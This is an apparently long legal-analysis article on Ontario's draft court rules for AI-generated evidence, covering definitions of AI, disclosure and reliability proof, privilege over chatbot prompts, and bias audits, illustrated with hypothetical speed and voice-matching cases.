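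The subcommittee made the narrower claim that its proposals dealt with issues the Evidence Acts do not explicitly address. Its July 2025 disclosure proposal supports that claim best. It would require a party offering AI-generated evidence to identify the software and the categories of data used to train it, and to show that the output is valid and reliable. Neither Act's electronic-records provisions require any of this. If an accident investigator's reconstruction software calculated the wrong speed for a car, the computer may still have worked properly and stored the result correctly, so proof of the system's integrity would not reveal the error. The law on expert evidence could expose it, but only if the party offering the result presented it through an expert or the judge treated it as expert evidence.

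In August 2025, 32 people, including judges, police, prosecutors and defence lawyers, reached a similar view at a Law Commission of Ontario roundtable on AI in criminal justice. *AI Evidence in Criminal Justice* (Fritsch, 2025) reports that they considered the electronic and business records provisions of both Acts poorly suited to AI evidence. They feared that courts may fail to examine systems that give invalid, unreliable or biased results if they presume that AI evidence has the same integrity as a routine electronic record.

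The argument over deepfakes is more evenly balanced. Wong's point that forgery is old is a strong one, and *Lenihan* shows that a court can deal with it. Grossman, the Waterloo researcher, answers that forgery has become easier. In *When Evidence Can Be Deepfaked, How Do Courts Decide What's Real?*, an article on Unpublished, she says that faking a signature once took some talent, whereas someone could now clone her voice in two minutes. She believes Canada's evidence laws need an overhaul. A low threshold for admission is easier to defend when few people can make a convincing fake, because most of the evidence admitted will be real. As forgery becomes easier, the same threshold gives less protection, even though the legal problem has not changed in kind.

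Judges could tighten the threshold themselves, as Jones's warning in *Medow* suggests. Silver, in *The Unclear Picture of Social Media Evidence*, doubts that such adaptation has worked well for digital evidence. She argues that courts "cut and paste" it into rules made for documents, although it moves and changes in ways that paper does not. The roundtable participants also noted that rules made through litigation can lag behind technology by years and produce narrow precedents. The Superior Court does not have to follow *Medow* or *Cheng*, and neither is a civil case.

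Lauwers defended the 2026 draft without relying on a gap in the statutes. He told Wilbur that courts need "enough transparency to test AI-generated material" and must stop fabricated evidence from distorting their decisions. Current law does not clearly provide what the first aim requires. The existing burden of proof is a reasonable start on the second, but neither Act specifies how much a challenger must show before the other side has to do more than meet the low threshold. The Judicial Council has suggested an answer, but judges do not have to follow it.

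Wong also wanted to know how new rules would interact with the existing framework. They could conflict with section 35 of the Ontario Act, which makes a record of an event admissible if a business made it in the usual course of its work at around the time of the event and the party offering it gives seven days' notice. The circumstances in which the business made the record may affect its weight but "do not affect its admissibility". Suppose the roofing company's phone system automatically uses AI to summarize every call, and the company offers one of the summaries as evidence without mentioning the AI. Under the 2026 draft, a judge who discovered this would presume that the summary is inadmissible. The company could reply that section 35 requires the judge to admit it and consider the role of AI only when deciding its weight, and that a statute prevails over a rule of court.

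## What counts as AI-generated evidence

The 2026 draft's presumption would apply to the roofing company's automatic call summary only if the summary counted as AI-generated. The summary is fairly easy to classify, since AI wrote the text. Evidence from cameras, video players and dictation software is harder, because these now use AI without their owners noticing. The only published wording relevant to these harder cases is in the July 2025 proposals, which defined artificial intelligence but used two different phrases for what AI must have done to the evidence.

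### The July 2025 definition

The subcommittee defined AI as "a collection of technologies that replicate human intelligence in processing information" through cognitive tasks such as perceiving, learning, reasoning, problem-solving, and understanding and generating language. It adapted this definition from one by the Sedona Conference, an American research institute where judges, lawyers and academics write guidance on litigation.

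The Ontario Bar Association supported that choice but wanted to replace "replicate" with Sedona's original word, "emulate", because AI "merely mimics" human thought by predicting sequences of words. That reason fits chatbots better than a program that sharpens video, but the change would still help a court. A party hoping to avoid disclosure could argue that its software does not replicate human intelligence, and many computer scientists would agree. It would be harder for that party to deny that the software imitates something people do.

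Both verbs compare software with people, which works badly for tools that do what nobody can do unaided. Law Times gives probabilistic genotyping as one example of acknowledged AI evidence. This software estimates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a particular person. Laboratories use it because the calculations are too long to do by hand, so it is odd to say that it replicates, or even imitates, an analyst.

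The Law Commission of Ontario thought the definition was too narrow. It read the words "replicate" and "cognitive" as limiting the rules to very complex systems, which would leave out simpler tools such as risk assessments and perhaps some software used to make deepfakes. The definition does not have to be read that way, since it never mentions complexity, and a program that scores a borrower's risk does work that a loan officer would call reasoning. But the wording should still be changed, because lawyers could argue the point in case after case.

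The commission proposed the definition used by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that sets policy standards. It defines AI as any machine-based system that "infers" from its input how to produce a result, which can be a prediction, a recommendation, a decision or "content". This avoids comparing AI with people, and "content" includes a cloned voice. The word "infers" is the main limit. It excludes a spreadsheet that adds up invoices, because the spreadsheet only follows steps that a person wrote.

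The commission wanted the rules to be consistent with the definition of AI in Ontario's Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024, which mirrors the OECD's. But that Act deals with public bodies such as ministries, which have staff to handle the consequences of a broad definition, unlike a homeowner suing over a leaking roof. England's Civil Justice Council instead wrote a definition specific to its consultation on court documents, with particular attention to generative AI, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

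The commission also suggested reviewing the definition every two years. The OECD has updated its own definition, so even broad wording can become outdated. A review alone could not change the rule, because new wording would need two committee votes and the Attorney General's approval.

### Generated, enhanced or modified

An AI tool may generate evidence or only enhance it. The law professor Mary Fan draws this distinction in *AI-Enhanced Evidence*, an article the Law Commission of Ontario quotes. AI-generated evidence includes a fake recording of threatening calls, built from samples of someone's voice, and a video in which a dead man addresses the court that is sentencing his killer. AI-enhanced evidence includes a clarified video, an enlarged image or a recording with improved sound. Fan considers digitally enhanced evidence far more common than deepfakes, and warns that the distinction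 between generated and enhanced material is "not a clear-cut dichotomy".

Some enhancement tools add detail the camera never captured. *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI-Generated Evidence* (Grossman and Grimm, 2025) discusses *State v. Puloka*, a Washington State murder case in which the defence offered versions of a bystander's phone video that an AI tool had enlarged and sharpened. In 2024 the court refused to admit them because forensic video analysts had not peer-reviewed or generally accepted the method. The defence's expert did not know how the tool had been trained or whether anyone had tested its reliability. According to Criminal Legal News, a forensic expert contrasted such tools with standard methods, which follow defined mathematical steps that another examiner can repeat.

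Lawyers have good reasons to enhance recordings. *Generative AI as Courtroom Evidence* (Feigenson and Carney, 2025) describes how an expert could use generative AI to make blurry images from a crucial incident clearer. The University of Colorado Boulder (2025) reports that this use is growing, but that AI sometimes makes mistakes when matching security footage to suspects.

The July 2025 proposals treated enhancement inconsistently. The disclosure proposal covered evidence "generated in whole or in part" by a system using AI, while the authenticity proposal covered evidence "generated or modified" by one. Canadian courts usually presume that different words in the same law have different meanings, so a lawyer could argue that sharpening a video with AI modifies it but does not generate any part of it. If a court agreed, the proponent would have no duty to disclose the sharpening, and the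 other side might never learn that it had grounds to challenge the video.

The Law Commission of Ontario wanted both proposals to cover enhancement. It suggested that the disclosure rule apply to evidence "generated or modified by a computer system", without the words "using artificial intelligence". Taken literally, that wording would cover every email and scanned invoice and make the definition of AI irrelevant. The omission was probably an oversight, since the Commission argues at length in the same submission about how to define AI.

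### Where the two categories come from

The 2026 draft sorts evidence by whether the party offering it has acknowledged using AI. Grossman developed that distinction with Paul Grimm, a retired United States federal judge. *The GPTJudge* (Grossman, Grimm and colleagues, 2023) had already considered both AI-generated material offered in court and genuine evidence that an opponent calls fake.

In their 2025 article, Grossman and Grimm call evidence "acknowledged" if the parties agree that AI generated, analysed or altered it. Their examples include the output of a hiring tool that a rejected applicant considers discriminatory, an AI-assisted analysis in an expert's report, and the enhanced video in *Puloka*. The parties argue about the tool, much as they would about any new scientific method. Evidence is "unacknowledged" if one side presents it as genuine and the other says that AI made some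 or all of it. In that case, they argue about whether the recorded event happened.

These disputes require different kinds of proof, which is the best reason for organizing the rules around them. A program's error rate can help a judge decide whether to trust its estimate of a car's speed, but not whether the landlord left the voicemail. Phone records could help with the voicemail.

The Ontario draft clearly draws on this work. The Law Society of Ontario reproduced several of Grossman and Grimm's articles alongside Lauwers's slides in April 2026, and Lauwers called the distinction "critical" that June. The July 2025 disclosure proposal also resembles an amendment to the American rules that Grossman and Grimm want. That amendment would require a party to describe the software and its training data and show that the results are "valid and reliable". The same categories appear in guidance for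 American trial judges, including the National Center for State Courts' *Evaluating acknowledged AI-generated evidence*.

Accounts of the categories differ in ways that could matter once the categories become law. Law Times describes acknowledged evidence as content enhanced by AI systems with "good science behind them". By that description, the output of a tool without good science behind it would not qualify, even if a party disclosed its use. Grossman and Grimm leave the quality of the science for the judge to assess. Their unacknowledged category also includes real recordings that an opponent wrongly calls fake, whereas Wilbur uses the term for material that is AI-generated.

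The categories reduce the need to distinguish generation from enhancement, but parties must still know which software they have to acknowledge, and they cannot disclose that a phone uses AI if they do not know it does.

### Five kinds of evidence

No court has applied these definitions, so the answers below are predictions based on their wording. The fourth column assumes that the tool counts as AI.

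| Evidence | AI under the July 2025 definition? | AI under the OECD definition? | Which July 2025 phrase fits? | Likely category in the 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone photograph that the camera processed automatically | Probably, if the camera recognizes faces or scenes | Yes, if it uses a trained model | "Modified" probably; "generated in part" arguably | Unacknowledged, if it counts at all |
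| Security video that a trained model sharpened | Arguable | Yes | "Modified"; "generated in part" arguably | Acknowledged, if disclosed |
| AI transcript | Yes | Yes | Both | Acknowledged, if labelled |
| Accident reconstruction based on physics equations | Probably not | Probably not | Both | Acknowledged, if it counts at all |
| Cloned voice offered as real | Probably | Yes | Both | Unacknowledged |

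Replacing "replicate" with "emulate" would strengthen the case for including the photograph, the video and the cloned voice, but would probably not change any other answer.

Suppose the roofing company photographs the finished roof. Many phones combine several exposures into one picture and use trained models to reduce noise or adjust faces and skies. The phone may never save an unprocessed version, so it is hard to tell what the software changed. NAPCO's *The End of Reality?* (2025) quotes Grossman, who says that truth is becoming "a matter of degree" and gives touched-up images as an example.

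Whether the security video counts as AI-generated evidence depends on how it was sharpened. A filter that increases contrast along edges by a fixed formula is not AI under either definition, so the rules would not apply to the video even if the filter made it misleading. A trained model that fills in a blurred licence plate is clearly AI under the OECD definition, but under the July 2025 wording, its owner could argue that sharpening a picture is not a cognitive task.

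A transcript made by software is the clearest case of AI-generated evidence, because the software must process language to produce it. It is also among the easiest to check if the recording survives. If a landlord says "number fifteen" in a voicemail and the software writes "number fifty", the judge can catch the error by listening to the recording.

Accident reconstruction is a standard example of acknowledged AI evidence, but some of the software used for it may not count as AI. A program that calculates speed from skid marks, using equations an engineer supplied, may fall outside both definitions, while one that uses a trained model to identify and track cars in video footage would be AI. A court could therefore use the AI rules to demand information about the second program but not the first, even if the first contained a serious mistake.

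Cloned voices are the main target of the rules, but the July 2025 definition does not clearly cover them. If a forger types the words himself, the software generates the sound but not the language. Courts would probably include cloned voices anyway, since the tasks the definition lists are only examples.

The July 2025 authenticity proposal did not cover forgeries made by cutting and rejoining real recordings by hand, however good the result. Its title extended to "other electronic evidence", but its text applied only to material that AI had generated or modified. Grossman and Grimm call a forgery made without AI a "cheap fake", and mention a 2020 video with slurred speech that made the American politician Nancy Pelosi seem drunk or demented. If the landlord could show that a recording had been tampered with, but not that AI had been used, she would have to rely on existing law.

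### What over-breadth would cost

A definition that includes phone photographs would burden people who have done nothing unusual. The July 2025 disclosure duty was mandatory, and the company's manager could not describe the data behind his camera's software or prove that it worked properly. The Ontario Bar Association considered the proposal too broad for lay witnesses. It argued that people defending a claim or proving their losses should be able to testify that they relied on AI, even if they cannot answer questions about how it works. It also expected that proving validity and reliability would require an expert. In a dispute over a few thousand dollars in repairs, the expert could cost more than the repairs.

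An overly broad definition also lets lawyers object to ordinary exhibits for tactical reasons. At Kyle Rittenhouse's 2021 homicide trial in Wisconsin, the defence objected to zooming in on a video with Apple's software because it might create new pixels. The law firm Quinn Emanuel (2025) cites that episode and *Puloka* as evidence that courts without a uniform standard have to improvise. The objection had some basis. NCSC (2024) warned courts that when someone zooms in on an image, AI may fill in what the software expects to be there. This matters when the dispute is about an object a few pixels wide, but hardly matters when it is about whether a roof has shingles.

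If parties had to disclose every use of AI, many would probably attach a standard warning to every photograph, and judges would soon ignore it. A better test would be whether AI could have changed the feature the party relies on. This would require disclosure for the reconstructed licence plate but not for the ordinary roof photograph, though parties would sometimes disagree about which features matter.

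The 2026 draft reduces this problem for acknowledged evidence, because a court "may" require details and could choose not to for ordinary photographs. The presumption against undisclosed material is more worrying, because the summary Wilbur reports includes no stated exception for a party who did not know that AI was involved.

### Whether the 2026 draft defines AI

It is unclear from public accounts whether the 2026 draft keeps a definition. Wilbur mentions none, and the definition was no longer a separate item in the three numbered rules that Lindsay discussed in December 2025. The subcommittee may have dropped it, or moved it either into one of those rules or into the general list of definitions in Rule 1.03.

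Leaving AI undefined would let judges adapt as the technology changes, and would avoid the argument over "replicate". But parties have to decide what to disclose before any judge considers their evidence. Without a definition or a list of exempt uses, a cautious lawyer would disclose everything, while a litigant without a lawyer might not realise they had anything to disclose.

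## Disclosure and proof of reliability when a party says it used AI

A party that tells the court it used AI must help the judge and the other side decide how far to trust the result. The July 2025 proposals would have set what every such party had to disclose. The 2026 draft would leave that to the judge, and it adds prompts to the possible disclosures, which can reveal how a lawyer plans to argue the case.

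### From a fixed duty to a judge's discretion

The July 2025 proposal required a party that said it had used AI to name the software, give the categories of its training data and show that the output was valid and reliable. The proposal used the word "shall" and gave judges no express power to excuse anyone. The duty to prove validity and reliability remained in December 2025, when Lindsay asked the subcommittee to add a bias audit to it.

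Naming the software and the data categories would have taken little work. The Law Commission of Ontario pointed out that a party could "identify" a program by giving its name, without producing the source code or anything else an opponent would need to assess it. A data category such as "traffic video" can be just as uninformative. An opponent who doubts a program that estimates car speeds would want to know where the video came from, when and how it was collected and labelled, and whether any of it was synthetic.

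The Commission did not object to a short list of initial disclosures, but it worried that courts would treat the list as the most a party ever had to disclose. It therefore asked that courts have the power to order further production when an opponent had reason to mount a challenge. For enhanced evidence, it wanted the initial disclosure to also include which portions the party had enhanced, what steps it took, and copies of both the original and the enhanced version.

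The 2026 draft goes some way towards that. According to Wilbur, the details a court "may require" include inputs and prompts, which were not on the July 2025 list. Inputs are the material a user gives the system to work on, such as a security video or a folder of emails. The draft also refers to "training data", which could require far more disclosure than "categories" did, unless the final text restores the narrower phrase.

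Replacing "shall" with "may" spares parties from having to explain ordinary phone photographs, but it could save them little other work. A careful lawyer who does not know whether the judge will ask for proof has to prepare it anyway, because an expert cannot test a program overnight during a trial. The benefit depends on judges deciding early, at a pretrial conference, what proof they will require.

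The Commission wanted parties to identify AI evidence when they produce it, early enough for an opponent to investigate the technology and find an expert. It was particularly concerned about urgent injunctions, some of which a court grants without notice to the other side. At those hearings only the judge can question the AI evidence, so a power to demand answers is more useful there than at an ordinary trial. Wilbur does not mention a deadline for disclosure.

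### Proving that a result is valid and reliable

As far as the public record shows, neither version specifies how much proof is enough. The Law Commission warned that people disagree on what "valid and reliable" means for AI. "Valid" could mean only that a system operates as its designers intended, which would not rule out incomplete or discriminatory results. The Commission also noted that systems can perform very differently in the real world than in a laboratory.

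A party might use test results to prove that a program is reliable. In a hypothetical case, a car hits a cyclist on a street with a 50 km/h limit. The cyclist offers a program's estimate, based on a shop's security video, that the car was travelling at 62 km/h. The program's maker tested it on 200 clips of cars whose true speed was known, and the estimate was within 8 km/h in 190 of them. The maker can therefore fairly advertise that the program is right to within 8 km/h 95% of the time. On that figure, the car was probably travelling at between 54 and 70 km/h, which is above the limit.

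But the collision happened at night, in the rain, and few of the test clips did.

| Test conditions | Clips | Estimates within 8 km/h | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, daylight | 180 | 179 | 99% |
| Rain, night | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| All clips | 200 | 190 | 95% |

The program guessed too high in all nine of the rainy misses. In four of them it was too high by at least 12 km/h, which is enough to record a lawful 50 km/h as 62. That is an error rate of about one in five for the 20 rainy clips, but with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 44%.

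The estimate still has some value. In 16 of the 20 rainy clips, the error was too small to explain the gap between 50 and 62, so the cyclist could argue that the driver was probably over the limit if there were no other evidence of the car's speed. A judge might admit the estimate but give it less weight, or tell the cyclist to have someone drive past the same camera on a wet night at a known speed. If the program had put the car at 110, its poor record in the rain would hardly matter. A fixed maximum error rate would therefore be a bad rule, because the acceptable error depends on what the parties are arguing about.

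The maker's headline figure was true but would have misled the court. An opposing party has to know to ask how many of the tests resembled the case. It also helps to know who ran the tests and whether the maker has updated the program since.

Reliability needs a separate check. If the program returns 62 every time it analyses the same clip, it is consistent, but 62 could still be too high. If the answer depends on where an operator marks the car's wheels, a second operator might get 55. Chatbots are harder to check because they usually choose words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. A party relying on a chatbot's analysis should run it more than once and disclose all the answers, including any that don't help its case.

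Some evidence can be shown to be reliable without error rates. The July 2025 wording called for proof that the "output or results" were valid and reliable, so a party could presumably check the specific output instead of proving how well the software performs in general. The roofing company's manager could compare the automatic summary of a call with the recording. This takes a few minutes, requires no expert, and provides better evidence about that call than any laboratory test. A party can't do this when no independent evidence remains to check the output against, as with the recorded speed of a car that has since driven away.

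### Models whose makers keep their training data secret

Most litigants will use a commercial product, and its maker may treat the training data as a trade secret. If so, the party offering the evidence cannot disclose that data. Under the July 2025 wording, the party might have complied by disclosing whatever categories of data the maker publishes, even one as vague as "publicly available text". If the final rule refers to the training data itself, a judge who required its disclosure would in effect exclude evidence produced with the product.

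A party in that position can still disclose the product's name and version, the date it used the product, the settings, and every input and output. It can also test the product on problems with known answers, as the cyclist could on a wet night. Clips filmed for a new test have an advantage over the maker's test clips because they cannot have been in the training data. If the maker's test clips were also among its training clips, the program may have done well on them for that reason, and nobody outside the company could tell.

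According to Lindsay, the Ontario government's internal AI playbook already describes different ways for officials to check a system for bias, depending on whether they have a commercial product, limited access to the model and its data, or direct access to both. Judges could take the same approach to validity and expect a hospital that built its own model to disclose more than a tenant who used a chatbot.

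Outside testing can show that a product makes mistakes but not why, so it is hard to predict where else the product will fail. Many products also run on standing instructions that the maker writes and the user never sees, so the roofing company could not disclose the instructions its phone system uses to summarize calls. Ontario courts can order a non-party to produce documents in some circumstances, but enforcing such an order against a software company in another country would be too slow and expensive to justify in all but a few claims.

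### Why prompts are different

The wording of a question can change what an AI system produces. Wilbur reports Lauwers's example of a prompt that asks an AI to compare someone's productivity at work with that of their peers. If the prompt asks instead about the person's *lack* of productivity, the result will be materially different. A language model continues the text it receives, so a question that assumes poor performance makes an answer about poor performance more likely. An employer defending a dismissal could present that answer as a neutral analysis, and a judge who saw only the answer couldn't tell that the question was slanted.

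Prompts may also be privileged, which means a party can lawfully withhold them from its opponent and the court. Solicitor-client privilege protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients made to seek or give legal advice. *AI, privilege and litigation strategy* (Caron and Guimond-Valcourt, 2026) explains that the Supreme Court of Canada has raised this privilege from a rule of evidence to a fundamental right, which lawyers now widely regard as quasi-constitutional. A procedural rule that forced lawyers to surrender privileged prompts would invite a challenge.

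Litigation privilege is separate, and it probably covers more prompts. It protects material created mainly for a current or reasonably expected lawsuit. A client can claim it for documents prepared without a lawyer, according to Law Times' *Your client is using ChatGPT. Is that a privilege problem?* If the roofing company's manager asked a chatbot to find weaknesses in the landlord's defence, he was preparing for litigation even though he was not talking to a lawyer. If he had used the chatbot to price the second roof before any dispute arose, neither privilege would apply. Businesses can be careless about such prompts, and Blakes' *Prompts and Production* (2026) warns that an opponent may use them to prove what a company did or intended.

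Under the 2026 draft, the judge decides whether to ask a party for its prompts, and the other side has no right to see them. The party can refuse, but Lauwers told Wilbur that the court might then exclude the evidence because it "may be so distorted by the prompt that it's unreliable or invalid".

This may force a party to choose between keeping its privilege and using its exhibit, which seems fair where the party has chosen to rely on the AI's answer. Ontario already treats experts in much the same way. As Lindsay notes, Rule 53.03 requires parties to disclose the instructions they gave an expert, and the expert must list the documents behind the opinion. An American federal judge has applied similar reasoning to AI. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) describes the case, in which an expert's team used prompts to pick the documents she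 would review. The judge held that those prompts were part of the basis for her opinions and that her side had to disclose them, though nobody had kept a complete record.

The comparison with experts is imperfect. A lawyer writes a letter of instruction knowing that the other side will read it, but a conversation with a chatbot may run to hundreds of messages and mix a request for a chart with frank remarks about a weak witness. A judge should therefore ask only for the prompts that shaped the exhibit, and lawyers would be wise to use separate conversations for producing evidence and planning the case.

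There are also ways to test an AI system's answer without showing the prompts to the other side. The employer could hand over the productivity records it used as inputs, and the dismissed worker could put a neutral question to the same system. If the answers agree, the original wording hardly matters. A judge could also read the prompts privately, as a Texas judge did in 2026 with a set of ChatGPT conversations. This is a problem if the same judge will decide the case, because she would have read one side's strategy, and the other side could not argue about wording it had never seen. A different judge could read the prompts instead, if one is available.

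### Rulings on prompts and privilege

Canadian courts have not yet settled whether prompts are privileged. Muir, in *ChatGPT, do I have a case?*, found no leading Canadian authority when he reviewed the foreign cases after June 2026. The law firm Lawson Lundell reported that no Canadian court had addressed whether parties must produce their prompts. Ontario judges will probably look at rulings from the United States and Britain, where courts have disagreed.

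In the ruling least favourable to AI users, *United States v. Heppner*, the American federal judge Jed Rakoff (2026) held that attorney-client privilege did not cover about 31 documents recording a defendant's exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Bradley Heppner, who faced fraud charges, had used Claude on his own initiative to outline his defence and later shared the results with his lawyers. Rakoff reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer, and that Heppner could not expect confidentiality when Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on users' data and disclose it to third parties. He also held that the documents were not work product, the American protection for material prepared for litigation, because Heppner's lawyers had not asked for them. He suggested that attorney-client privilege might have applied if they had.

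A federal court in Michigan took the opposite view in *Warner v. Gilbarco* that same month. The plaintiff in an employment case had no lawyer and had used AI to prepare her documents. Craig and Schonfeld recount in *Early court decisions on generative AI* that the judge refused to make her produce them. The judge reasoned that chatbots "are tools, not persons", so using one does not waive protection the way telling a secret to another person can. The court held that a litigant loses work-product protection only by disclosing material to an adversary or in a way that makes it likely to reach one.

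Other American courts then followed *Warner*. On 3 June 2026, Texas judge Grant Dorfman held in *Tate Group v. Legacy Automotive Capital* that a non-lawyer's ChatGPT conversations could be work product. He had first read them in private, according to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026). The next day, in *Assini v. Hayward*, a New York state judge quashed a subpoena for a litigant's entire ChatGPT account, according to the law firm Jones Walker.

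Even courts that protect prompts have ordered parties to disclose other items on Ontario's list. In *Morgan v. V2X*, a Colorado federal court made a self-represented plaintiff name his AI tool. He had not shown that the name would reveal his strategy, and his opponent had a legitimate interest in knowing which system had received its confidential information. Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* reports that the plaintiff in *Tate* kept its conversations private but had to disclose the discovery materials it had shared with ChatGPT. These rulings suggest that an Ontario judge could ask for the system's name and the materials given to it with little risk to privilege, though asking for the prompts would be harder to justify.

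Whether using an AI tool breaches confidentiality may depend on the tool. In *Munir*, a British immigration tribunal held that a lawyer who put client documents into an open tool such as ChatGPT had placed them in the public domain, which breached confidentiality and waived privilege. Craig and Schonfeld note that the tribunal treated closed tools differently. According to Muir, the *Morgan* court allowed parties to put confidential information into an AI tool only if the contract barred the provider from training on the data, keeping it, or passing it on beyond what the service required. Large law firms can buy tools on those terms, but people without lawyers are more likely to use free ones.

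An Ontario court would probably protect privilege more than Rakoff did. Blakes' *AI and Legal Privilege* describes litigation privilege in Canada as broader than work-product protection under New York law. Toronto litigator Robert Ben told Law Times that he expects Ontario judges to ask what the client was using the tool for, since they have consistently rejected automatic rules about waiver. He still advises clients to assume that chats on consumer tools are not private. One risk, according to Mondaq's *Privilege in the GenAI World*, is that a client who types a lawyer's advice into a public chatbot could be treated as having disclosed it outside the lawyer-client relationship.

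In most of these cases, including *Heppner* and *Warner*, a party's opponent wanted to see its preparation, and the party was not asking the court to rely on what a chatbot had said. Under the Ontario rule, the party withholding its prompts would also be asking the judge to believe the AI's answer. The ruling that required disclosure of the expert's prompts is closer to that situation. So even if Ontario courts adopt *Warner* in full, a judge could still exclude the exhibit of a party that withheld its prompts.

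### The cost of proof

The Ontario Bar Association wanted the subcommittee to clarify that the disclosure rule covered only factual evidence, since a separate proposal set a six-part test for AI output used in place of an expert's work. The association also expected lay witnesses to need an expert's help to prove reliability, so it suggested two ways to avoid hiring one in every case.

One option was a list of approved programs. The association noted that courts had in effect already approved commercial case-law databases and some document-management software. It asked whether they could do the same for AI tools under stated conditions, such as proof that the party had used the right inputs and prompts. That would suit a stable product with a narrow purpose. But commercial AI models change often, and a judge who approved one would have only the evidence in that case, perhaps with no expert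 on the other side. If a court had approved the speed program based on its 95% figure, an injured cyclist or accused driver who disputed its estimate in a later case would have had to challenge the approval too.

The other idea was a reusable certificate from a computer scientist, stating that a program gives valid and reliable results when used properly or under listed conditions. The vendor could supply it in each new case, and the court would presume the evidence acceptable without hearing from the expert unless the other side wanted to challenge them. This is the better proposal because the maker, who has the test data, vouches for the program, and the manager needs to testify only about what he typed and what he gave it. A certificate limited to "dry, daylight conditions" would also have exposed the cyclist's problem at once.

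Vendors would have a commercial reason to certify leniently, though, and an opponent who suspected this would still have to pay an expert to challenge the certificate. Certificates would not reveal a user's honest mistakes either. The association separately wanted a procedure for accidental misuse, such as a badly worded prompt.

The Law Commission worried more about the party facing AI evidence. Suppose the driver's insurer, rather than the cyclist, had offered the speed estimate, and it showed that the car was under the limit. The cyclist has no lawyer, the claim is worth $60,000, and an expert would charge $15,000 to examine the program. Under the July 2025 version, the insurer would have had to provide its proof without being asked, although the cyclist might not have understood it. Under the 2026 draft, the insurer has to provide it only if someone asks. A cyclist without a lawyer may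 not know that a 95% success rate can hide a 55% one, so much depends on whether the judge raises the issue.

The move from "shall" to "may" therefore helps people of modest means who offer AI evidence and can hurt those who must answer it. A judge can correct for this by excusing the tenant who offers a chatbot transcript and pressing the insurer for test results broken down by weather and time of day. The access-to-justice clause the Commission requested would give judges an express reason to do so, but it would not establish whose access comes first when both sides are short of money or provide funds for an expert.

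Early notice and further production would help the cyclist more. If she had the program's name and the test results months before trial, she could at least ask the maker how many of its clips it had filmed in the rain. The judge's power to require "supporting evidence" seems broad enough to cover those results. Wilbur's account does not mention a notice period or an access-to-justice clause, and it does not say whether the drafters took up the certificates.

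## Bias in AI evidence

A high overall success rate can hide errors that mainly affect one group. According to Wilbur's account of the October 2026 summary, sampling bias and the kind of discrimination the Ontario Human Rights Code prohibits are both "priority concerns" for acknowledged AI evidence.

### Sampling bias and discriminatory bias

A system has a sampling bias if the examples its makers trained it on differ in some important way from the cases it later assesses. The speed program in the cyclist's case may have one if its makers trained it mostly on clips of dry streets in daylight. That would affect anyone who has an accident in the rain.

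Discriminatory bias puts people at a disadvantage because of a characteristic the Code protects, such as race, ethnic origin, sex, age or disability. The Code applies to areas such as jobs, housing and services. An organization can break the Code unintentionally if it applies a neutral rule that burdens one group more heavily and cannot justify that rule.

A program can discriminate even if its training data are complete. If a company's managers used to pass over women, a program trained on every promotion decision the company has made will learn to rate women lower. Deleting each person's sex from the records may not help. Lindsay gives the example of a loan program that penalizes part-time work and gaps in employment, both of which are more common among women.

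The two kinds of bias can also occur together. Suppose the landlord in the roofing case has a Tamil accent and says that another woman left the voicemail. The company offers the result of a voice-comparison program, which identified the voice as the landlord's. The program's maker tested it on 1,000 pairs of recordings, each pair from two different women, and it correctly reported no match for 970 of them (97%).

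But 950 of those pairs came from women who grew up speaking English in Canada, and the program wrongly matched only 19 (2%). The other 50 pairs came from women with Tamil accents, and it wrongly matched 11 (22%). Fifty pairs is a small sample, but even a true rate of 12% would be six times the rate for the other women. A judge who heard only the 97% figure would treat the match as strong evidence against the landlord, although about one in five strangers with her accent might also have matched.

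Real systems have shown larger differences. Lindsay cites a 2019 study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that most commercial facial-recognition systems were biased, falsely identifying African-American and Asian faces 10 to 100 times more often than Caucasian ones. Those figures are seven years old, so they are weak evidence about any particular product now on sale, but they show how much error rates can differ between groups.

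### The argument for waiting and the Law Commission's reply

The July 2025 proposals did not mention bias, as two responses pointed out. The Ontario Bar Association noted that the disclosure test did not address bias. The Law Commission of Ontario wanted parties to audit any AI system behind expert evidence for bias, and accepted that this would be "a novel requirement".

According to Lindsay's paraphrase, Lauwers gave two reasons at the town hall that October for leaving bias out. The first was that bias, which includes both human rights problems and unrepresentative samples, is a necessary part of all AI. The second was that there is no agreed method of measuring it. The minutes' shorter version is that bias "can be very difficult to detect".

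All AI is biased in a technical sense, since a system with no tendency to favour some answers over others could not predict anything. This is a reason to specify which biases matter, as the Code already does for discrimination. The lack of an agreed measure of bias is the more serious problem.

In her reply of 1 December 2025, Lindsay accepted that bias is hard to detect and does not matter in every case. But she pointed out that validity and reliability have no agreed measure either, yet the subcommittee was willing to require proof of those. Judges could decide which tests for bias were good enough. They already decide discrimination cases without a formula. In *Fraser v. Canada* (2020), the Supreme Court of Canada found no "universal measure" of how large a statistical disparity must be.

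Fairness is only partly comparable to validity. A test drive past the camera can show how far off the speed program is, but people who agree on every fairness measurement can still disagree about which one matters.

Lindsay also argued that testing for bias is already common. Canadian federal departments that use AI in administrative decisions must state whether they have checked how it performs for people of different genders, ages, races and disabilities. New York City requires employers to audit automated hiring tools for race and gender bias and to publish the results. These examples show that testing is possible, but the requirements apply to organizations that chose and run the system. A tenant who offers a chatbot's translation of a letter as evidence is much less able to test the chatbot.

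According to Law Times, the Ontario Court of Justice's internal guidance on AI includes avoiding algorithmic bias and making sure that data are representative. It would be odd for courts to ignore bias in software that produces evidence when they care about it in software that helps judges work.

Lindsay also argued that nobody can cross-examine an AI system. A lawyer can question a human expert, who has a duty to be impartial, about the assumptions behind an opinion. The lawyer can also question whoever ran the program, but that person may know nothing about its training data. An audit would supply some of the missing information. Lindsay added that the December 2025 draft mentioned bias in its deepfake rule but not in its rules on disclosure and expert evidence, and she could see no reason for the difference.

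### Audits on request

By December the Commission was asking for audits only when a party or the court wanted one. Under its wording for the disclosure rule, a party would have "to provide an audit for bias" if another party or the court suggested that this was necessary. For expert evidence, the facts or data would have to be "valid, reliable and representative". If a party or the court required it, the expert rule would also call for "auditing the AI system for fairness", including any biases or assumptions in its design or data. The party would have to produce the audit's process and results in court on request.

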